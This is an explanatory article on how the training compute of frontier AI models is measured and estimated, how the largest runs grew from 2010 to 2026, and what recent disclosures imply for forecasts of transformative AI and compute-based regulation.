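# Training compute of frontier AI models and the effective compute gap to transformative AI

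## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train one AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. According to NVIDIA, its H100 chip, which Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, does at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The largest runs use many thousands of such chips for months and total $10^{25}$ FLOP or more, so researchers count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than a run of $10^{24}$, and a doubling is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude.

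A language model consists mostly of a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in Llama 3, an English token averages about four characters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives text and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned the structure of language and a great deal about the world, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) uses "post-training" for all later training, which tunes the model to follow instructions, suit human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. Reinforcement learning (RL) is part of post-training. The model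 attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Inference is running the finished model. The parameters no longer change, and the compute used depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes, including any reasoning it produces before it answers. Forecasters treat inference compute separately from training compute, although the two are partly interchangeable, because a developer can often get a better answer either from a larger training run or by letting the model reason for longer.

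AI forecasters count training compute to estimate how far today's training runs are from what transformative AI would need. Transformative AI means AI able to do most or all cognitive work, though authors set the threshold differently. Forecasters express the gap as the compute that would be enough to train such a system divided by the compute of today's largest runs, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. They usually state both quantities in "effective compute", which accounts for better methods getting more out of each operation. If the ratio were 1,000 and effective compute grew tenfold every year, the gap would close in three years. The compute needed for transformative AI is the harder quantity to know, but the compute used to train most leading models is also an estimate, and sometimes a rough one.

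### Why forecasters count operations

Compute would be a poor yardstick if it had no regular connection to how good a model is. The best-known evidence for a connection comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. The results fit a short formula:

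$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the pretraining loss, which measures the model's average error in predicting text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14 percent. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for a limited number of training tokens. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

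Adding parameters or tokens takes more compute, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between them. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a model with twice the parameters should be trained on twice the tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) includes the derivation, in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with compute raised to the power $(a-b)/(a+b)$. Because the fitted values of a and b are nearly equal, that power is close to zero, and the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter as compute grows. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks.

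The original coefficients were wrong, as it turned out. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and its coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with Chinchilla itself and with the paper's other two methods. The new fit brings the ratio back to about 20. It has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Putting those values into the formula, with the best division between parameters and tokens at each budget, gives these losses:

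| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor E | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 2.141 | 0.324 | |
| $10^{23}$ | 29 billion | 0.57 trillion | 2.032 | 0.215 | 0.109 |
| $10^{24}$ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | 0.143 | 0.072 |
| $10^{25}$ | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
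| $10^{26}$ | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| $10^{27}$ | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.859 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor, so halving that remainder takes roughly 49 times the compute. The step from $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP reduces loss by less than a fifth as much as the step from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$, but takes 10,000 times as much compute. Forecasters work in orders of magnitude because progress depends on the factor by which compute grows, so adding the same fixed amount repeatedly soon makes almost no difference.

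The experiments behind the formula stopped below $10^{23}$ FLOP, so the table's values from the second row on are extrapolations and may be unreliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation by fitting the formula to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. The formula described the full original data well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the smaller and larger runs increased.

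The formula also doesn't predict which skills come with a given drop in loss, or prediction error. For Llama 3, Meta's engineers tried to predict skill from training compute in two steps. First they related compute to the probability that a model gives to the correct answers of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Then they related that probability to the share of questions the model gets right, which follows an S-shaped curve. On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, the method extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the final model's score. That is a good result, but for one benchmark. Scores can jump while loss falls slowly because the same small gain changes the score a lot in the middle of the S-shaped curve and hardly at all near its ends.

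### Two ways to estimate a run

Anyone who knows how large a model is and how much text went into it can count the operations directly. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out the reasoning. For each token that passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. This is the forward pass, the prediction itself. To find out how to shift the parameters, the training program makes a backward pass through the same network, which costs about twice as much, another 4N. With D tokens the total is

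$$C \approx 6ND$$

Inference needs only the forward pass, so running a model costs about a third as much per token as training it.

The other way starts from the machines:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is always well below one because chips wait for data from memory and from one another.

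Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is one of the few very large models whose developer has published enough to calculate training compute both ways. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure.

For the second method, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. That is $1.11 \times 10^{11}$ chip-seconds, and would take about 78 days on 16,384 chips, the most Meta used at once. In the main configuration on 16,384 chips, each H100 achieved about 400 trillion operations per second, a utilisation of roughly 41 percent. Multiplying the chip-seconds by this rate gives $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 17 percent more than the first method.

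Two factors plausibly explain most of that difference. First, the chips were not working all the time. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over one 54-day period, most of the unexpected ones caused by faulty hardware, and it puts useful training time at a little over 90 percent of the total. If the 30.84 million hours include the lost time, the hardware figure falls to about $4.0 \times 10^{25}$. Second, the 6ND rule gives a slightly low figure because it omits the operations that relate each token to earlier ones in the input, which grow with the square of the input's length. NVIDIA counts $2.17 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP for this model to process one sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is 9 percent above 6ND and would raise the total to about $4.1 \times 10^{25}$. The two calculations share almost no inputs, yet they agree at roughly $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A single H100 running at the speed Meta achieved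 would take about 3,000 years to perform that many operations.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which contain many parallel blocks and pass each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula must be the number of active parameters, those used for a given token. For example, *UberWeb* (2026) lists the open-weight model Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. With its 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B, when Trinity Large used about a thirtieth of that model's compute.

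One cannot safely estimate training compute from a model's size alone by assuming 20 tokens per parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users will train a smaller model on far more tokens, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For example, *UberWeb* reports that Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter.

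### What the count leaves out

A training compute figure usually covers only the final version of the model, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives as the common convention (Epoch AI is the research group whose data most compute forecasts use). The figure therefore excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments. Meta, for example, pretrained a series of small models to choose the size of its flagship, on budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. Even the largest of these used less than a three-thousandth of the final run's compute, so leaving them out probably makes little difference. A large run that a company abandons could be a much bigger omission, and outsiders would seldom hear of it.

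How to count RL compute is less settled. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* has a field for fine-tuning compute, but calculating 6ND with the number of pretraining tokens counts only pretraining, and Meta's $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ is explicitly a pretraining figure. The omission mattered little while post-training was short. It matters more for models that learn from very large numbers of attempts, because RL uses compute both to generate the attempts, at about 2N operations per token, and to train on those that are kept, at the usual 6N. The hardware method would count all of this compute if the published chip-hours cover the RL stage, but people outside the company often can't tell whether they do.

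The 6ND formula counts the compute used to train on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, but not the compute used to write it. If the writing model is as large as the model in training, writing a single draft adds 2N FLOP per token to the 6N used for training, or a third. In Meta's post-training of Llama 3, a model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and a second model picked the best one for use as training data. By the same arithmetic, writing the answers took between three and ten times as much compute as a single pass of training on the selected ones. This hardly affects Llama 3's total, because its post-training data were small next to its 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens. If a developer made a large share of its pretraining text in the same way, 6ND would miss most of the compute used.

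A similar gap arises when a company uses a large model to improve a small one. Meta used its 405B model to improve its smaller Llama models during post-training. The compute recorded for the 8B model excludes all the compute used for the 405B model, even though some of the 8B model's quality comes from the larger model.

### When a developer discloses nothing

Most leading companies no longer publish parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours for their best models. Missing data was already a problem in 2024, when Rahman, Owen and You, in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models above $10^{23}$ FLOP whose training compute they could establish, and another 86 that might exceed that level but had no confirmed training details. They urged developers to report training compute.

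When there are clues about the hardware, estimators use the second method and guess the missing terms. Epoch AI's guide *Estimation* gives typical utilisation for large runs as 30 to 50 percent. Suppose Meta had revealed only that it used 16,384 H100s in the 16-bit format, and an outsider judged that the run lasted between two and four months. The low ends of both ranges give $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the high ends give $8.4 \times 10^{25}$, so the right answer lies within a range that spans a factor of a little over three. With less information, the range widens quickly. An outsider who knew only the size of the cluster might count all 24,000 of its chips, although this run used at most 16,384. An H100 is also twice as fast in the 8-bit format as in the 16-bit one, so a wrong guess about the number format alone can double the estimate.

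Some estimates are inferred from a developer's comments about training cost. For its list of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, Epoch AI relied on comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It inferred a range from $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which spans almost an order of magnitude. Estimates for the same run also change as the estimators revise their assumptions. That list gives $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for xAI's Grok 3, with the label "high-precision", while a table of chip counts on Epoch AI's site gives $3.5 \times 10^{26}$.

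When there are no clues about a model's inputs, Epoch AI estimates its compute from its performance, a method it calls imputation. For each of several benchmarks, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the undisclosed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models perform better with the same compute, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

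To test this method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of one model at a time and estimated it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was fairly close, at $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP against the true $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, but the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high, at $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ against $1.0 \times 10^{24}$. If compute grows fivefold a year, the average error equals about six months of growth, and a fivefold error equals a full year. Errors of this size are acceptable in a forecast whose other inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

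One reason to worry more than the average error suggests is that imputation is unreliable for the very models that now matter most. Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because much of their score comes from inference compute. Nor did it apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others and had presumably benefited from more efficient methods, which would have made the compute estimate too high. For these models, Epoch AI lists no estimate, only its judgement that they probably exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP.

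The second is circularity. If researchers estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, a graph of scores against compute will show a relationship whether or not one exists. Imputed figures can help estimate how large a run probably was, but they are not evidence that larger runs make better models. A dataset that mixes them with measured figures can mislead anyone who does not check the labels.

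*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public record as of 12 August 2026. Costa had set out to build a forecast linking compute to capability but found that the data would not support one. He measured capability by the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Of 62 selected systems, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a time horizon, but only seven had both.

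The overlap is so small because compute estimates and METR time horizons are available for different parts of the industry. All 35 open-weight systems in the sample, those whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed release of 2026 that Costa selected. The sample is curated, not a census, so the exact shares would differ in another selection. The pattern would be less likely to change, since it follows from who publishes what. The missing values also can't be treated as random, which is the usual remedy, because a company's decision to withhold its compute is related to how recent the model is and how the company does business.

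Costa draws a line through the seven systems, but only as a description. The systems are close together in time, and methods, data, model families and inference effort changed along with compute over that period, so seven points are too few to separate their effects.

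## How the largest training runs have grown from 2010 to 2026

The compute used to train milestone AI systems doubled every 17 to 29 months until about 2010, and every 4 to 9 months after that. This means annual growth rose from between 1.3 and 1.6 times to between 2.5 and 8 times. The figures come from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which covers 121 systems from 1952 to 2022. The earlier pace roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The later pace coincides with the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

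The date of the change is imprecise. The data show no sudden jump, and starting the deep-learning period in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly alters the result. The paper also distinguishes a third era, from late 2015, when large companies began training models 100 to 1,000 times larger than the rest of the field's. Compute for these very large models seemed to grow more slowly, doubling about every ten months, or growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. That rate underestimated later growth. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in May 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. At 2.3 times a year, compute would have reached $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by July 2025, when the largest known run was more than 20 times that size.

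A summary of the same work, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), states that compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, with a doubling every five to six months. These figures are inconsistent, because doubling every 5.5 months for twelve years multiplies compute by about 80 million. The larger figure probably comes from comparing a small system of 2010 with the largest of 2022, which gives far more growth than a line through the middle of the data would. The choice of 2010 system matters because, in Epoch AI's data, one vision model of May 2010 used $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP and a language model of that September used $5.4 \times 10^{16}$, about 150 times as much.

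### Fitting the trend line

Researchers get a growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and finding the straight line that best fits the points:

$$\log_{10} C = \alpha + \beta t$$

C is training compute, t is the date in years, and β is the number of orders of magnitude that compute gains each year. Compute therefore grows by a factor of $10^{\beta}$ each year and doubles every $12 \times 0.301/\beta$ months. If compute grows fivefold each year, β is 0.70 and the doubling time is 5.2 months.

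Epoch AI calculates its margins of error with a method called the bootstrap. It draws a new sample of models at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and fits the line again. It does this 1,000 times, and the range covering the middle 90 percent of the slopes is the 90 percent interval. This interval shows how much the slope depends on which models are on the list. It does not account for bias in the whole list, such as a shortage of estimates for the newest models.

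The choice of models matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, fits the line to several groups:

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 1,200 times |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 4,200 times |
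| Ten largest at release, without AlphaGo | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 | 1,300 times |
| Ten largest at release, with AlphaGo | 2018 to 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 | 390 times |
| All notable language models | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 | 77,000 times |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 | 3,100 times |

A model counts as notable if, for example, its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, or many people use it. Notable language models grew fast mostly because they were catching up with the largest AI models of any kind. They were small in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. They caught up around 2020, and their growth then slowed to about the general rate. A forecaster who extended the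 growth rate of 9.5 would have overestimated later growth, because the catch-up could happen only once.

The estimated growth rate barely depends on how many models are in the top group. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the five largest to the twenty largest, and the estimate stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. It changes more under the 2022 paper's definition, which counted a model as large-scale if its compute was well above the average for its period. That rule gives 3.7 times a year on the 2024 data, compared with 5.3 for the ten largest models.

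Including just two systems, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. AlphaGo Zero used about as much compute as GPT-3 did two and a half years later, mostly to simulate games. Excluding both programs is defensible for a trend in language models, but reinforcement learning (RL) has since become a large part of language-model training, which now also uses compute to generate practice attempts.

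A single line fits the ten largest models badly, even without the AlphaGo programs. Epoch AI compared it with lines that bend or break, using a score that penalises each extra adjustable number. The bent line scored better in all 1,000 resamplings, with growth slowing around 2018. One plausible reason is that early experiments used only a small part of the compute available to researchers, so they could grow quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, somewhere above $10^{22}$ FLOP. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation. It summarises recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year.

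Epoch AI's current figure is at the top of that range. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, defined as the five largest by compute at release, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The 90 percent interval is four to six times a year. Over five years, the low end would multiply compute by about 1,000 and the high end by nearly 7,800.

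### Landmark runs

Epoch AI checked its 2024 result by starting from GPT-3 and extending it at 4 and 5 times a year. This gave $1 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and $4 \times 10^{25}$ to $8 \times 10^{25}$ for December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra appeared. Both estimates fall inside the range. That was a fairly easy test, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were already in the data behind the two rates. Models released since then make a harder one:

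| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 extended at 4 to 5 times a year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an image classifier | Sep 2012 | $5 \times 10^{17}$ | | Operations per image times images processed |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | | Operation count, mostly simulated games |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | starting point | Published parameters and tokens |
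| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | $1$ to $3 \times 10^{25}$ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Gemini Ultra | Dec 2023 | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $4$ to $8 \times 10^{25}$ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | about $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2$ to $6 \times 10^{26}$ | Ten times GPT-4 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | $3.5$ to $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | $2$ to $6 \times 10^{26}$ | Two Epoch AI estimates |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $0.4$ to $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ | Epoch AI's estimate |
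| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | $0.4$ to $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | Epoch AI's judgement |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | perhaps $3 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.3$ to $5 \times 10^{27}$ | An outside guess |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | $0.6$ to $2.6 \times 10^{27}$ | $2$ to $8 \times 10^{27}$ | Reported chips and days |

From AlexNet to Grok 4, compute grew a billionfold in a little under thirteen years, or fivefold a year. The trend also held up under the harder test through July 2025, although Grok 4 is near the bottom of the trend's range. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put above $10^{26}$ FLOP. There is much less evidence for the period after Grok 4, and it mostly falls below the trend's range.

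### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to continue the old pattern of growth. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the model used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. No single cluster available to OpenAI was big enough for the training run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, saying that OpenAI had to spread it over several. Because of the model's size, OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o.

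GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as its extra compute would predict, based on tmychow's estimate of the usual benefit of more pretraining. That estimate comes from eight Llama 3 models, which differ little in method because Meta released them all within eight months. But competitors had found cheaper ways to make a better product. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

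GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and at that pace GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP. But OpenAI probably used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new methods and more post-training, a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

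In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain performs equally well after the same $2 million of post-training, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

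OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and got a still better model, but Epoch AI argues that post-training at that scale would have taken too long. The model has to attempt a huge number of tasks, and each attempt takes more time and compute when the model is larger. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and more good training tasks, at a time when Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI inferred this from outside OpenAI, though it fits what OpenAI released.

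Although the final run was smaller, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates based on press reports of the company's projections. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Forecasters count the final run, so their figures can fall while a company's total compute grows.

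Epoch AI expected the dip to be short. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### An estimate for GPT-6 Astra

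That prediction appears to have been right. Infobae reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 graphics processors at its Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, over 90 to 120 days. The hardware method from the previous section turns this into an estimate, given four assumptions:

- The processors are Nvidia GB200s or GB300s, the types installed at Abilene, each with a peak of about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second in the 16-bit format.
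- OpenAI used either that format throughout or the 8-bit format, which doubles the peak.
- Utilisation was between 30 and 50 percent, the usual range for large runs.
- All 100,000 processors worked on this one model for the whole period.

| Number format | 30% utilisation, 90 days | 40% utilisation, 105 days | 50% utilisation, 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | $5.8 \times 10^{26}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ |
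| 8-bit | $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{27}$ |

A reasonable central guess is $10^{27}$ FLOP, within a factor of two or three. Even the lowest value is nearly three times the GPT-4.5 estimate and slightly above the Grok 4 estimate.

The fourth assumption is probably the weakest. If the 90 to 120 days include a long RL stage, the true figure could be lower than the table's, because a model writes its attempts one token at a time and the processors spend much of that time waiting for memory. If the period covers only pretraining, the total is higher. The published cost of $500 million to $1 billion doesn't help decide between these cases, because it comes from the same numbers. Running 100,000 processors for 90 days at $2.50 an hour costs $540 million, and running them for 120 days at $3.50 an hour costs just over $1 billion.

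### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. IT之家 reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability. With the 16-bit format and 40 percent utilisation assumed above, OpenAI's 100,000 processors at Abilene would perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in under twelve days, at a cost of $70 million to $100 million.

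Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the same figure that day in reply to OpenAI's proposal that developers use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest account of his argument. Kaplan wrote that capability gains now come mostly from better algorithms, so pretraining loss indicates a model's ability much better than total training compute does. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP in a single run. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need a great deal of it.

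McCandlish's claim covers only "most of the Claude models we released this year". Anthropic sells models in several sizes, so the claim could be true of most releases without being true of the largest. In the 5.5 generation, for example, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are all smaller than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. The claim also doesn't cover unreleased models. Kaplan's charts show three of these, from August, September and November 2026. The latest is well ahead of Fable 5.2 on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, scoring 186.3 to 179.4.

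McCandlish confirmed on X that the count covers post-training, which includes RL, as the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. This rules out the obvious explanation, that Anthropic kept pretraining small and put the rest of its compute into RL. Two other possibilities remain. A smaller model's total may leave out the compute a larger model used to write its training data. And if a new version continues the training of an older one, its figure depends on whether Anthropic counts the earlier compute again.

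Outside estimates had been far higher. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the economics of large training runs, had put Mythos 5, another of Anthropic's largest models, at $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. The calculation, posted with *My picture of the present in AI*, starts from the one to two gigawatts of computing capacity that a leading AI company had in late 2025. It assumes that 300 megawatts of this went to one run, enough for about 200,000 H100 chips or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either set does about $4 \times 10^{20}$ 8-bit operations per second, so three months at 40 percent utilisation comes to $1.3 \times 10^{27}$.

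That arithmetic is reasonable, but it estimates how much compute a company could use for a run, and Anthropic seems to have chosen to use much less. Nesov revised his figures the day after the disclosure. He had guessed $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for the Opus 4 models and now considered a quarter of that, assuming half as many chips and the 16-bit format instead of the 8-bit one. His working estimate for Fable 5 is now about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. He thinks McCandlish's statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 being above $10^{26}$ FLOP and several earlier Opus models being below it. That seems right, but only Anthropic can confirm it.

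Anthropic released Mythos only two months after Opus 4.6, with a large jump in ability. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cause might be an unusually large increase in training compute. Nesov's new numbers are still consistent with this, since $3 \times 10^{26}$ is four times his revised figure for Opus 4. His estimates are all lower than before, but the ratio between the two models is about the same.

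In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger, in a note reposted by Willison (2025). However, most of its 2026 releases also stayed below $10^{26}$ FLOP.

The disclosure matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use $10^{26}$ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$. McCandlish acknowledged that this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs. He also argued that regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single runs.

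Reactions on LessWrong focused on international agreements. backslashN called the news bad for proposals that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms, on the reasoning that only monitored clusters would be large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier models need less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, many more clusters are large enough. Nesov was less alarmed because he reasoned that if Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and the methods of 2026 cut the requirement to a third, a model of that level would still need about $10^{26}$, and one like Fable 5.2 would need more. By his estimate, monitors would have some margin, but not much, since further improvements in method would lower the requirement again.

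### The trend after mid-2025

The largest training run no longer reliably produces the most capable model, a change that began well before Anthropic's disclosure. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the trend for the largest runs implies growth of more than 50 times. On AECI, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 149. In 2026 Infobae listed several benchmarks on which Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra, which probably took more compute to train. Size still helps when the methods are the same, as GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 shows, but compute is a much weaker guide to which model is better when the models come from different companies or years.

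Epoch AI's headline figure of five times a year is good evidence for growth up to Grok 4 but weak evidence for anything later. Epoch AI's list of main findings, as archived in September 2026, still gave Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though it was by then more than a year old. A model can join the five largest only if somebody has estimated its compute, and few public estimates exist for the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI also reports growth of about 10,000 times since 2020, which is what five times a year would produce in 5.7 years. This suggests that the trend line is based mainly on models released before the end of 2025.

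More data might not have changed the headline growth rate much. If compute had grown exactly fivefold a year from January 2020 to the middle of 2025 and then stopped growing, a straight line fitted in November 2026 to models spread evenly over the whole period would still give growth of 4.2 times a year. That is within Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6, so the interval cannot rule out a recent halt.

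The best direct evidence on the past year is therefore the rough estimate for Astra. If Astra used $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the middle value for the 16-bit format, the record grew only 1.7-fold a year between Grok 4 and Astra. If it used $2.6 \times 10^{27}$, the highest value, the record grew about fourfold a year, nearly matching the old trend. Growth would also have been faster if a company has done a larger run without announcing it. Growth has probably slowed since mid-2025, but this rests on one uncertain estimate, and a reasonable forecaster could still disagree.

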